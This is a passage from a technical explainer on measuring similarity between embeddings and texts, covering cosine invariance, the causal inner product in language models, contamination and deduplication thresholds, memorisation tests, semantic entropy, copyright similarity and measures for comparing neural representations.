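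One remedy is to train the model on cosines, and another is to compare predictions instead of embeddings. In the example, the users' predicted scores are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the cosine between them is 0.6 under every rescaling.

### Word vectors and language models

Older word embeddings can be transformed in more ways without changing the model's fit. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) examines LSA, word2vec and GloVe, which all fit the product of a matrix of word vectors and a matrix of context vectors. Any invertible matrix can transform the word vectors without changing this product if its inverse transforms the context vectors, so the dimensions can be mixed as well as stretched. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve the cosines between word vectors. For vectors with d entries, this leaves d(d + 1)/2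 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines without changing the fit, or 45,149 for d = 300.

Researchers used to rank word-embedding methods by how well their cosines matched human judgments of word similarity. Carrington and colleagues point out that a method may have ranked highest partly because of which of its equally good solutions it happened to produce. They suggest either adding a constraint that determines the cosines or choosing the transformation that best fits human judgments. The constraint is mathematically natural but, they note, may not give the best results on word tasks. Fitting the transformation makes the cosine a distance learned from human judgments, so it depends on whose judgments are used and in what context.

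Large language models have the same freedom in their last layer. The network turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has an output vector γ(y) for each token y (usually a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to e^(λ(x)·γ(y)). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, note that replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y), and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x), leaves these probabilities unchanged for any invertible matrix A. An objective that depends only on the probabilities therefore can't determine the angles between these vectors, however deep the network is.

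This matters for the linear representation hypothesis, the popular idea in interpretability research that models represent concepts as directions in these spaces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. If A can be any invertible matrix, a claim that two concepts are at right angles is neither true nor false until someone specifies how to measure angles.

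### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose that the directions of causally separable concepts should be at right angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be translated into both languages at once.

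Checking this for every pair of concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues add an assumption. If somebody draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning its value on one concept should say nothing about its value on a separable concept. Knowing that the word is French, for instance, shouldn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the list of words, and not ordinary text, where French passages might happen to be mostly about men. It leads to the formula

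⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where u and v are concept directions and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. This is the causal inner product. It has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, with a matrix that comes from the model's vocabulary instead of human judgments.

The formula cancels the rescaling. Suppose the vocabulary has variance 1 along both axes and no correlation between them, and two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 changes the directions to (3, 1) and (3, −1), but also raises the variance along that axis to 9. The formula divides by this variance, so the inner product is still 9/9 − 1 = 0.

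However, the right-angle principle doesn't fully determine the formula. With d dimensions, it leaves d positive numbers free, and these set the scale of each concept relative to the others. As with colour and shape, knowing that two respects are independent doesn't determine how much weight each should get. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing the numbers, so they set them all to 1. The model they tested has 4,096 of them.

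Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, such as male to female, singular to plural and English to French, in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. To get a direction for each concept, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of matching words, such as "king" and "queen". For 26 of the concepts, the differences for individual word pairs pointed roughly the same way. The exception was the relation of a thing to its parts, such as a bus to its seats. Under the causal inner product, the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, but those for related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not.

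They also used the formula to alter the model's predictions. After "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female direction to λ(x) changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". It did not change the relative probabilities of "king" and "King", which differ only in capitalization.

The ordinary inner product also worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, although under it the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many separable concepts. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the ordinary inner product failed to capture the meanings, while the causal inner product still put separable concepts at nearly right angles.

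Near-right angles are weaker evidence that concepts are separable than they seem. Multiplying by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), called whitening, spreads the vocabulary evenly in all directions, and in a high-dimensional space this makes nearly all directions close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same formula to a later paper's tests and got near-right angles for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. It also got them for categories of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin", and even for output vectors from an untrained model. The post doesn't explain why related concepts in LLaMA-2 had values well above zero, so the formula does pick up some structure. But taking a value near zero as a sign that two concepts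 are separable, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does for languages, requires comparing it with values for random directions.

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the formula helps carry concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, they whitened each language's vectors, rotated one set onto the other, and compared the result with rotation alone. Whitening did better than rotation alone in 50.3% of cases. Fake whitening, which stretched randomly chosen directions by the same amounts, did better in 51.0%. So the particular directions in the formula gave no measurable benefit for this task, which is only one of the formula's possible uses.

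Whitening also gives more weight to differences along the directions in which the vectors vary least. Acharya and colleagues found that, in 13 of the 17 models, concept directions lay closer to these low-variance directions than random directions did, which would make magnifying them useful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also reports that a method for extracting interpretable features from output vectors failed without whitening. But *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) found that, in six encoders, whitening reduced the leading directions' share of embedding length from 66–69% to 9–27%. Most of the length then came from directions in which the embeddings had hardly varied before whitening. This is an improvement only if those directions contain meaning rather than noise.

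### Distance along a curve

Models often represent the months as a loop, because some concepts don't fit on a straight line. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, January is 1.41 from April in a straight line and 2 from July, although July is twice as many months away. Measured along the circle, the distances are 1.57 and 3.14, which have the right ratio.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which this works in general. It assumes that, for nearby values of a feature such as the date, cosine similarity falls as the values move apart. Adding up many short steps then gives the distance along the curve. The paper proves that shortest paths along the curve match shortest paths between the feature's values, up to a choice of unit. Cosine similarity therefore has to be reliable only over short steps.

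But the lengths of the short steps still depend on how the space is scaled. Stretching one axis by a factor of 3 turns the circle of months into an ellipse. A one-month step that was 0.52 long becomes 0.67 in one part of the curve and 1.51 in another, even though a compensating change elsewhere could keep the model's predictions the same. The unit of length can also differ between features, so measuring short steps doesn't determine how to weight one feature against another.

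The model's behaviour gives some independent support for measuring distance along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted one curve to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays and months, and another to the probabilities that the model gave to each weekday or month as its answer. Distances along the two curves were strongly correlated. Distance along the activation curve therefore seems to matter to the model's output, at least for these concepts. The curve is easy to choose for weekdays and months because their order is already known, but it is much less clear what curve "justice" or "debt" should lie on.

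### From outputs to representations

Outputs may be easier to compare than representations, and comparing them can reveal something about the representations. When two models of the kind described above give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors use all the available dimensions, one model's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the outputs are close but not identical.

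The answer depends on how one measures closeness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence almost ignores unlikely outputs. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, this adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence. Yet the representations may have to differ a lot to produce that gap. Nielsen and colleagues therefore compare logits, the raw scores λ(x)·γ(y) that the model turns into probabilities. They centre the scores so that they add up to zero for each input, and define

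d_logit² = the average over inputs x of Σ_y (u_y(x) − u′_y(x))²,

where u and u′ are the two models' logits. They then prove that

m_CCA ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (m μ).

Here m is the number of dimensions, and μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of the m directions they use. The mean canonical correlation, m_CCA, is 1 when the two sets of representations are linear transformations of each other. If m = 50, μ = 2 and d_logit² = 10, for instance, m_CCA must be at least 0.9.

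A small Kullback–Leibler divergence also limits the logit distance, but only weakly. If no output has a probability below τ, then d_logit² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. When τ is one in a million, that factor is about 760 million.

Their experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. They trained student models to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds and also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence classified the birds well, but a simple linear classifier could recover the attributes from their embeddings only slightly better than chance. When students matched the logits with one version of the loss, the linear classifier's accuracy was within 17 percentage points of its accuracy for the teacher, but these students were somewhat worse at classifying the birds.

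The cosine is still unreliable despite this result. Even when the logit distance is zero, the representations match only up to an invertible linear transformation, the kind of change that moved the cosine between the films from 0 to 0.8. The bound does protect information that a linear classifier can read. The logit distance isn't a neutral measure of meaning either, since it weights a difference in the score of a rare surname the same as an equal difference in the score of "not".

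### How word frequency distorts the cosine

The cosine can also be systematically wrong, as Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found with BERT in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*. They took 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "avoid" has the same meaning in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball", but "carry" has different meanings when someone carries camping gear and when sound carries over water. The researchers counted two uses of a word as having the same meaning if the cosine between their embeddings was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data.

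Among the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold. Frequent words tend to have more meanings, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for this. The effect seems to arise partly because BERT spreads the uses of a frequent word over a larger region. Across 39,621 words, the size of the smallest ball containing ten uses of a word had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

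Adjusting the cosine for word frequency barely helped. On a second dataset, with ratings from 1 to 10, the cosine alone explained 44.3% of the variation in people's judgments, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6%. These figures show that one threshold can be too strict for some words even when it is the best available on average. BERT dates from 2018, however, so they don't show how large the distortion is in current encoders.

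### Alike in one respect

Suppose an encoder had none of these faults. It would still give two sentences a single cosine, and for many pairs no single number is right:

- The surgeons finished the operation in two hours.
- The bomb squad finished the operation in two hours.

The sentences are alike in how long the work took and unlike in what the work was. Researchers call the task of judging similarity in a stated respect conditional semantic textual similarity. A test can present each pair twice, once with a respect in which the sentences are alike and once with a respect in which they differ. Like LPIPS and DreamSim with images, an encoder that reads only the sentences gives the same score both times. (Whether two texts count as the same for a given purpose is a further question, which needs a threshold as well as a respect.)

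Many recent embedding models accept an instruction along with the text. Qwen3-Embedding, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2025, lets users put a short description of the task before a search query. Google's gemini-embedding-001, from the same year, instead takes a label from a fixed list, such as semantic similarity or classification. The encoder processes a written instruction and the text as one sequence, so the instruction can affect how it represents every later word. As in the faster version of TPIPS, similarity in a given respect is the cosine between two embeddings made with the same instruction. "Compare how long the work took" should bring the surgeons and the bomb squad close together, and "compare the kind of work" should move them apart.

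Search engines often add the instruction only to the query, because they would otherwise have to encode every stored document again for each new instruction. The similarity is then no longer symmetric, so using the surgeons' sentence as the query and the bomb squad's as the document can give a different score from the reverse. A threshold chosen under one instruction may not suit another, because each instruction produces different embeddings.

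An encoder may also follow the instruction only partly. Developers train these models largely on descriptions of tasks, such as finding a passage that answers a question, and "how long the work took" is a different kind of request. In the image experiments, the encoder behind TPIPS already accepted instructions, but it matched people's votes about named aspects better after further training on such votes. A developer who wants to compare sentences by duration would need human judgments about duration to check whether the instruction works.

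## When two texts count as the same

People who build and study language models often need a yes-or-no answer about two texts. They may want to know whether a test question was already in the training data, whether two web pages are duplicates, whether a model has reproduced a protected passage, or whether two answers mean the same thing. They usually compute a similarity and compare it with a threshold, and the answer can depend on which similarity they compute. Take three short sentences:

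- A: The shop closed after the war ended.
- B: After the war ended, the shop closed.
- C: After the shop closed, the war ended.

Word overlap is the Jaccard index of the two sets of words. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, counted here in whole words. Two-way entailment holds if each sentence follows from the other.

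| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap of three-word sequences | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Edit distance | 6 | 2 |
| Two-way entailment | yes | no |

B means the same as A, while C reverses the order of events. Word overlap treats both as identical to A. A rule that allows up to five edits rejects B and accepts C, and a rule that requires an overlap of 0.8 in three-word sequences rejects both. Entailment correctly identifies which text has the same meaning as A, but it would be a poor test of copying, because two historians could write A and B independently.

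### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score is misleading if the model has already seen the questions, so developers search their training data for word sequences that also occur in the benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for any run of eight tokens shared with a benchmark item. The developers removed the matching documents, which made up at most 0.026% of any part of the data. They acknowledge that this search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

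Shorter sequences produce false matches. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a model that screens prompts for attacks, first compared texts by runs of four characters. That rule removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples, so the paper switched to three-word sequences. *MixtureVitae* (2025) uses 13-word sequences, but first drops common words and exam instructions, since many unrelated tests contain a phrase like "choose the correct answer".

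Developers also choose how much of a question has to match. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) checks a question's 50-character strings against the training data, and calls the question clean if it finds fewer than 20% of them and dirty if it finds at least 80%. Because developers make these choices differently, their contamination rates are hard to compare. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes this point about two well-known analyses, one of GPT-3 and one of the web corpus C4, which used sequences of different lengths.

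Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these rules miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for texts that reword a benchmark question's task, set a more general task, or supply the key insight. They used embeddings to find candidates and language models to judge them. They found at least one such text for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then applied published rules to the confirmed pairs.

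| Rule | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-token sequence, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character string, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the first judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contains the other. But that judge also accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. If its errors were independent, that rate would produce at least one false match among 100 candidates for more than 99% of problems. The 100% rate for MBPP therefore depends heavily on the second model, which rechecked the flagged pairs. The rates also depend on the number of candidates, and the CodeForces rate falls from 75.9% to 28.4% when only the closest match counts.

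Their training experiments give a better reason to care about reworded questions. After they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about the same amount on the other half, which it had not seen in any wording. In a more realistic test, where duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10–11 points. So even a perfect search for copies of each question wouldn't rule out this effect on a score.

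Training on the texts closest to MuSR by cosine similarity barely changed accuracy, and Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a similar topic isn't enough. But even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion.

### Duplicate documents

Developers also remove near-duplicates within the training data, so that a model doesn't learn the same page hundreds of times. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so many of them use a method called MinHash:

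1. Split each document into overlapping word sequences, for example of three words.
2. Use a hash function to give each sequence a number that looks random, and keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat with other hash functions, say 128 in total, to get a list of 128 numbers for each document.
4. Estimate the Jaccard index of two documents by the share of positions at which their lists agree.

This works because every distinct sequence in the two documents is equally likely to get the smallest number. The documents' smallest numbers match only if that sequence occurs in both, which happens with probability equal to the Jaccard index. With 128 hash functions, the estimate of an index of 0.8 is typically within about 0.035 of the true value.

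A common threshold is 0.8, but its strictness depends on the length of the text. Changing one word in the middle of a text changes three of its three-word sequences. For a text of 20 words, the index falls to 15/21, or 0.71, so the two versions count as different. For a text of 100 words, it falls to 95/101, or 0.94, so they count as duplicates. The rule also misses a short article pasted whole into a page five times as long, because the index is only about 0.2. Two 300-word flood warnings that differ only in the county and the day have an index of about 0.96, so they count as duplicates, and deleting one would remove a warning about a different flood.

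A threshold on embedding similarity can flag duplicates with different wording, but it also flags texts that are merely on the same subject. In the Olmo 3 data, only 60–85% of the sampled pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. With UniXcoder, an encoder for code, the same threshold flagged 0.20% of the confirmed MBPP pairs.

### Memorised passages

To test whether a model has memorised a passage, researchers usually give it the beginning and check whether it continues with the exact original text under greedy decoding, where the model chooses the most likely token at every step. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) instead counted a passage as memorised if the model would produce a continuation within five token edits of the original at least once in 1,000 attempts,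 even if greedy decoding never did.

The tests used OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 passages from Wikipedia pages in its training data. Each test gave the model 50 tokens and examined the next 50.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and passages, the reported memorisation rate is more than four times as high under the loosest test in the table as under the strictest. The true rate under the loosest test may be even higher, because Cooper and colleagues add up the probabilities of only the most likely continuations. More than a trillion continuations lie within two substitutions of a 50-token passage, too many to search in full.

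Two texts can fail an exact-match test because of a trivial difference. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B had a 0.777 probability of producing a version that differed from the original only by a single space after a dash. Across the novel, 1,606 passages counted as memorised only when the test allowed edits, and 1,289 of these had zero probability of an exact match.

A looser test could also count continuations that a model reached by chance, such as the next entries in a predictable list. Cooper and colleagues checked for this with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia pages written after OLMo 2's training data ended. Almost none matched, which is good evidence that five edits is not too many for detecting memorisation in text of this kind. Five edits may not be the right limit for judging harm, because a phone number with one wrong digit is a single edit from the original but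 may belong to somebody else.

### Answers that mean the same

Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use sameness of meaning to estimate when a language model is likely to be making something up. They ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the semantic entropy, which is high when the answers are spread over many groups. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) gives,

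H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose ten answers all have different wording. If each counts as its own group, H is ln 10, or 2.30. If six of them name Paris, three Lyon and one Nice, H is 0.90, and if all ten name Paris, it is 0.

Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, as judged by a language model. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies this rule strictly, which can separate answers that a person would group together. If five answers are "Paris" and five are "Paris, France", the judge may find no entailment from "Paris" to "Paris, France", since there is also a Paris in Texas. The entropy H is then 0.69, although all ten answers refer to the same city.

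A looser rule can group answers that disagree. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine above 0.75. If half the answers are "the drug raises blood pressure" and half are "the drug lowers blood pressure", their cosine could easily exceed 0.75, because they share a topic and nearly all their words. H would then be 0 instead of 0.69, and the method would miss the uncertainty it is meant to detect.

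Strict logical equivalence is transitive, but a model's judgments of it may not be. According to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with one representative of every existing group. The order of the answers can therefore change the measured uncertainty. Suppose the model judges X equivalent to Y, and Y to Z, but not X to Z. If Y comes first, all three answers join its group and the entropy H is 0. If X comes first, Z starts a new group and H is 0.64.

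### Substantial similarity in copyright

Courts also have to decide when one text is too close to another. In US copyright law, a claimant must show both actual copying and substantial similarity to the parts of the work that copyright protects. Copyright protects an author's expression, which in a novel can include the plot and characters, but it doesn't protect facts.

In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss a claim by authors who argued that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. Dike, Ding and Webb's *Authors’ Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes two of the outputs, a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel with a newly invented heir to the throne. Stein held that a reasonable jury could find both substantially similar to Martin's work, because they used its setting,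 plot and characters. He had earlier rejected a similar claim about summaries of news articles. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that he distinguished the cases because the news summaries repeated elements that copyright doesn't protect, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

This ruling decided only that the claim could proceed, leaving open whether fair use would excuse the outputs. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to decide the case without a trial (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). News summaries may also infringe copyright. In November 2025, another New York judge let publishers proceed against the AI company Cohere. Tobitt's *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (2025) reports that the publishers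 had adequately alleged outputs "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles.

None of the text measures above would reproduce these decisions. A summary of a few hundred words may share almost no eight-word sequences with a novel of nearly 300,000 words, and its edit distance from the novel is very large. A news report that repeats another report's facts and quotations may share many sequences with it and still be lawful. A program could compare only the protected elements, but someone would first have to identify them and decide how much each matters to the work, which is what the parties usually disagree about.

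A fixed number would also be easy to evade. If five edits counted as copying, a copyist could make six. Programmers made this argument against GitHub under a different US law, which forbids removing copyright notices from copies. They said that if only identical copies counted, someone could avoid the law by changing one word on a page. The National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* reports that an appeals court agreed in September 2026 that a copy need not be identical. The programmers still lost, because they hadn't shown that GitHub's tool removed notices from copies of their code.

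Measurements can still help to show that copying took place. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German music-rights organisation, over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce with some errors. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court reasoned that the matching text was too long and complex to be a coincidence. Edit distance is good evidence on that point. The court also held, without relying on a maximum number of errors, that the errors didn't matter because the original lyrics remained recognisable. OpenAI has appealed.

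## Comparing the representations of two networks

Researchers often want to know whether two networks represent things in the same way. For example, they may compare a model trained on pictures with one trained on text, or a vision model with recordings from a brain. Subtracting one network's embedding of an input from the other's doesn't work. The embeddings may have different lengths, such as 768 numbers and 4,096. Even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one embedding has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other, because different embeddings can give the same outputs, as with the film vectors.

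*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) explains the usual way around this problem. The researcher picks N items and works out how they relate to one another within each network separately. This gives two N × N tables whose rows and columns stand for the same items. The researcher can then compare the relation between "cat" and "dog" in one network with the same relation in the other, without knowing what any coordinate encodes.

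### Four measures

Let X and Y be the embeddings from two networks, with one row per item, after subtracting the average row from each.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience.

1. Compute the distance between every pair of items in X, and do the same in Y.
2. Write each set of N(N − 1)/2 distances as a list, with the pairs in the same order.
3. Correlate the two lists, usually with Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which uses only the order of the distances.

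RSA(X, Y) = ρ(distances in X, distances in Y)

RSA with Euclidean distances gives the same score when either space is rotated or reflected. If it uses a rank correlation, the score also stays the same under any change to either space that keeps all its distances in the same order. The researcher has to choose the distance and the type of correlation.

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares dot products instead of distances. The linear version has these steps:

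1. Compute the dot product of every pair of rows in X to get a table K, and do the same in Y to get a table L.
2. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results.
3. Divide by the sizes of the tables.

CKA(X, Y) = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables of pairwise similarities between inputs. It doesn't change when a representation is rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled, but it does change when a single axis is stretched. Canonical correlation, the older measure used in the logit-distance bound, is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, the 2019 paper that proposed CKA for neural networks rejected this broader invariance as too permissive because it makes trained and untrained networks look alike.

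**Procrustes distance** rotates one set of embeddings onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm over all the entries. X and Y need the same number of columns, so the researcher may first have to reduce the wider one. Scaling both to norm 1 first makes the distance independent of overall scale too. Unlike RSA and CKA, this distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which helps when clustering many networks.

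**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** asks only which items are close.

1. For each item i, list its k nearest neighbours in X, N_X(i), and in Y, N_Y(i).
2. Count the items on both lists and divide by k.
3. Average over all items.

m_k(X, Y) = (1/N) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

It ignores every change that leaves the lists as they were, however much the distances change.

### A four-item example

Suppose three networks each place photographs of a cat, a dog, a horse and a lorry on a line.

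| Network | Cat | Dog | Horse | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

Network B differs from A only in that the dog has moved by 1, which changes its nearest neighbour from the cat to the horse. In network C the lorry is much further away, but every item keeps its nearest neighbour.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
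| RSA, rank correlation | 0.94 | 1 | C |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.85 | B |
| Procrustes distance, both scaled to size 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.75 | 1 | C |

(For items on a line, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the positions, which makes it easy to check.)

The measures give different results because large distances dominate CKA and Procrustes distance but don't affect neighbour overlap. Which measure is useful depends on what the networks are for. A search engine that returns the closest match would work the same with A and C, but would return a different match for the dog with B. A system that flags unusual items by their distance from the rest would give almost the same results with A and B, but would flag the lorry far more strongly with C.

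### Testing the measures

Researchers have tried to find the best measure by testing which ones respond to differences that matter. Khaous and Wisniewski summarise two early attempts. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt altered representations in ways known to change what a network computes, and found that only some measures changed in response. In 2023, Davari and colleagues showed that CKA can be moved to arbitrary values without materially changing what the network computes. Network C suggests how this could happen, since moving one item far away lowers CKA but doesn't change the result of any nearest-neighbour search.

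The ReSi benchmark (Klabunde et al., 2025) is a much larger test. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Each combination has ten training runs that differ only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs of networks. The benchmark checks whether the pairs that a measure rates as less similar also differ more in accuracy, or in their outputs on individual inputs. A measure that ranks the 45 pairs perfectly would score 1. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports recent scores, including those of its own measure, AD-CKA, which combines several layers of each network before comparing the networks.

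| Measure | BERT, accuracy | SmolLM2, accuracy | BERT, outputs | SmolLM2, outputs | ResNet-18, accuracy | VGG-19, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

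BERT and SmolLM2 are language models, and the last two columns are for image classifiers. No measure does well everywhere, as ReSi also concluded. Many of the scores may be noise. Even if the 45 pairs were independent, chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.15, so scores below about 0.3 would be hard to tell from zero. The pairs aren't independent, because they share ten networks.

AD-CKA also did best on the hardest of Ding and colleagues' tests, which measures how well the distance between BERT models' representations tracks the difference in their accuracy on unusual text. On one of the test's two tasks, AD-CKA's best correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes distance and 0.23 for CKA. Even at 0.41, AD-CKA is a weak guide to how differently two models will behave.

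These tests also assume that networks which perform differently should have different representations. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on data with independent noise and measured how well neighbours in one network predicted neighbours in the other. Agreement always increased with less noise, but not always with more training data, because it dipped near the point where a network has just enough parameters to fit every training example. Networks that agreed more didn't always make better predictions, which is a reason to be cautious about the assumption.

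### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The choice of measure matters most in the debate over *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether the networks learned from images, text or other data. The idea resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the paper included measurements.

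*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, which was run by Huh and colleagues. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They measured the overlap between each picture's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours, searching all pairs of layers for the best match. The overlap was larger for better language models. If the trend continued until the representations were the same, it would hardly matter whether a model had learned from pictures or from text.

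### Similarity by chance

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level can rise as networks get larger, and this rise could be mistaken for convergence.

For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours listed for each item and n is the number of items. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, each neighbour in one network has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the other network's list, so the chance score is about 0.01. The chance level does not depend on the network's width, meaning the number of entries in its embeddings.

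The score that CKA gives by chance depends on the widths of the networks. Each coordinate of one network has a small accidental correlation with each coordinate of the other. CKA in effect squares these correlations and adds them up, so they can't cancel. If the networks have d_x and d_y independent coordinates of variance 1, the sum over n inputs averages d_x d_y/(n − 1). If both networks have width d, the chance score after normalization grows roughly in proportion to d/n.

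*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average centered kernel alignment (CKA) between two networks when the items of one are randomly shuffled. This average is √(p_X p_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and p_X and p_Y are the two networks' effective dimensions. A network's effective dimension is the number of directions in which its embeddings vary appreciably. With 1,024 items, two networks that each have an effective dimension of 50 would have an average CKA of 0.05 by chance. If each had an effective dimension of 400, the average would be 0.39.

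Searching for the best pair of layers raises the chance level further. Two networks with two layers each have four pairs of layers, while networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would be about 1 standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 768 about 3.2. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but a high score by chance is still more likely with deeper networks.

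Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with null calibration:

1. Compute the score that the study will report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the items of one network, so that a picture of a bridge might be paired with a caption about a cat. Use the same shuffle in every layer and compute the whole score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
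4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

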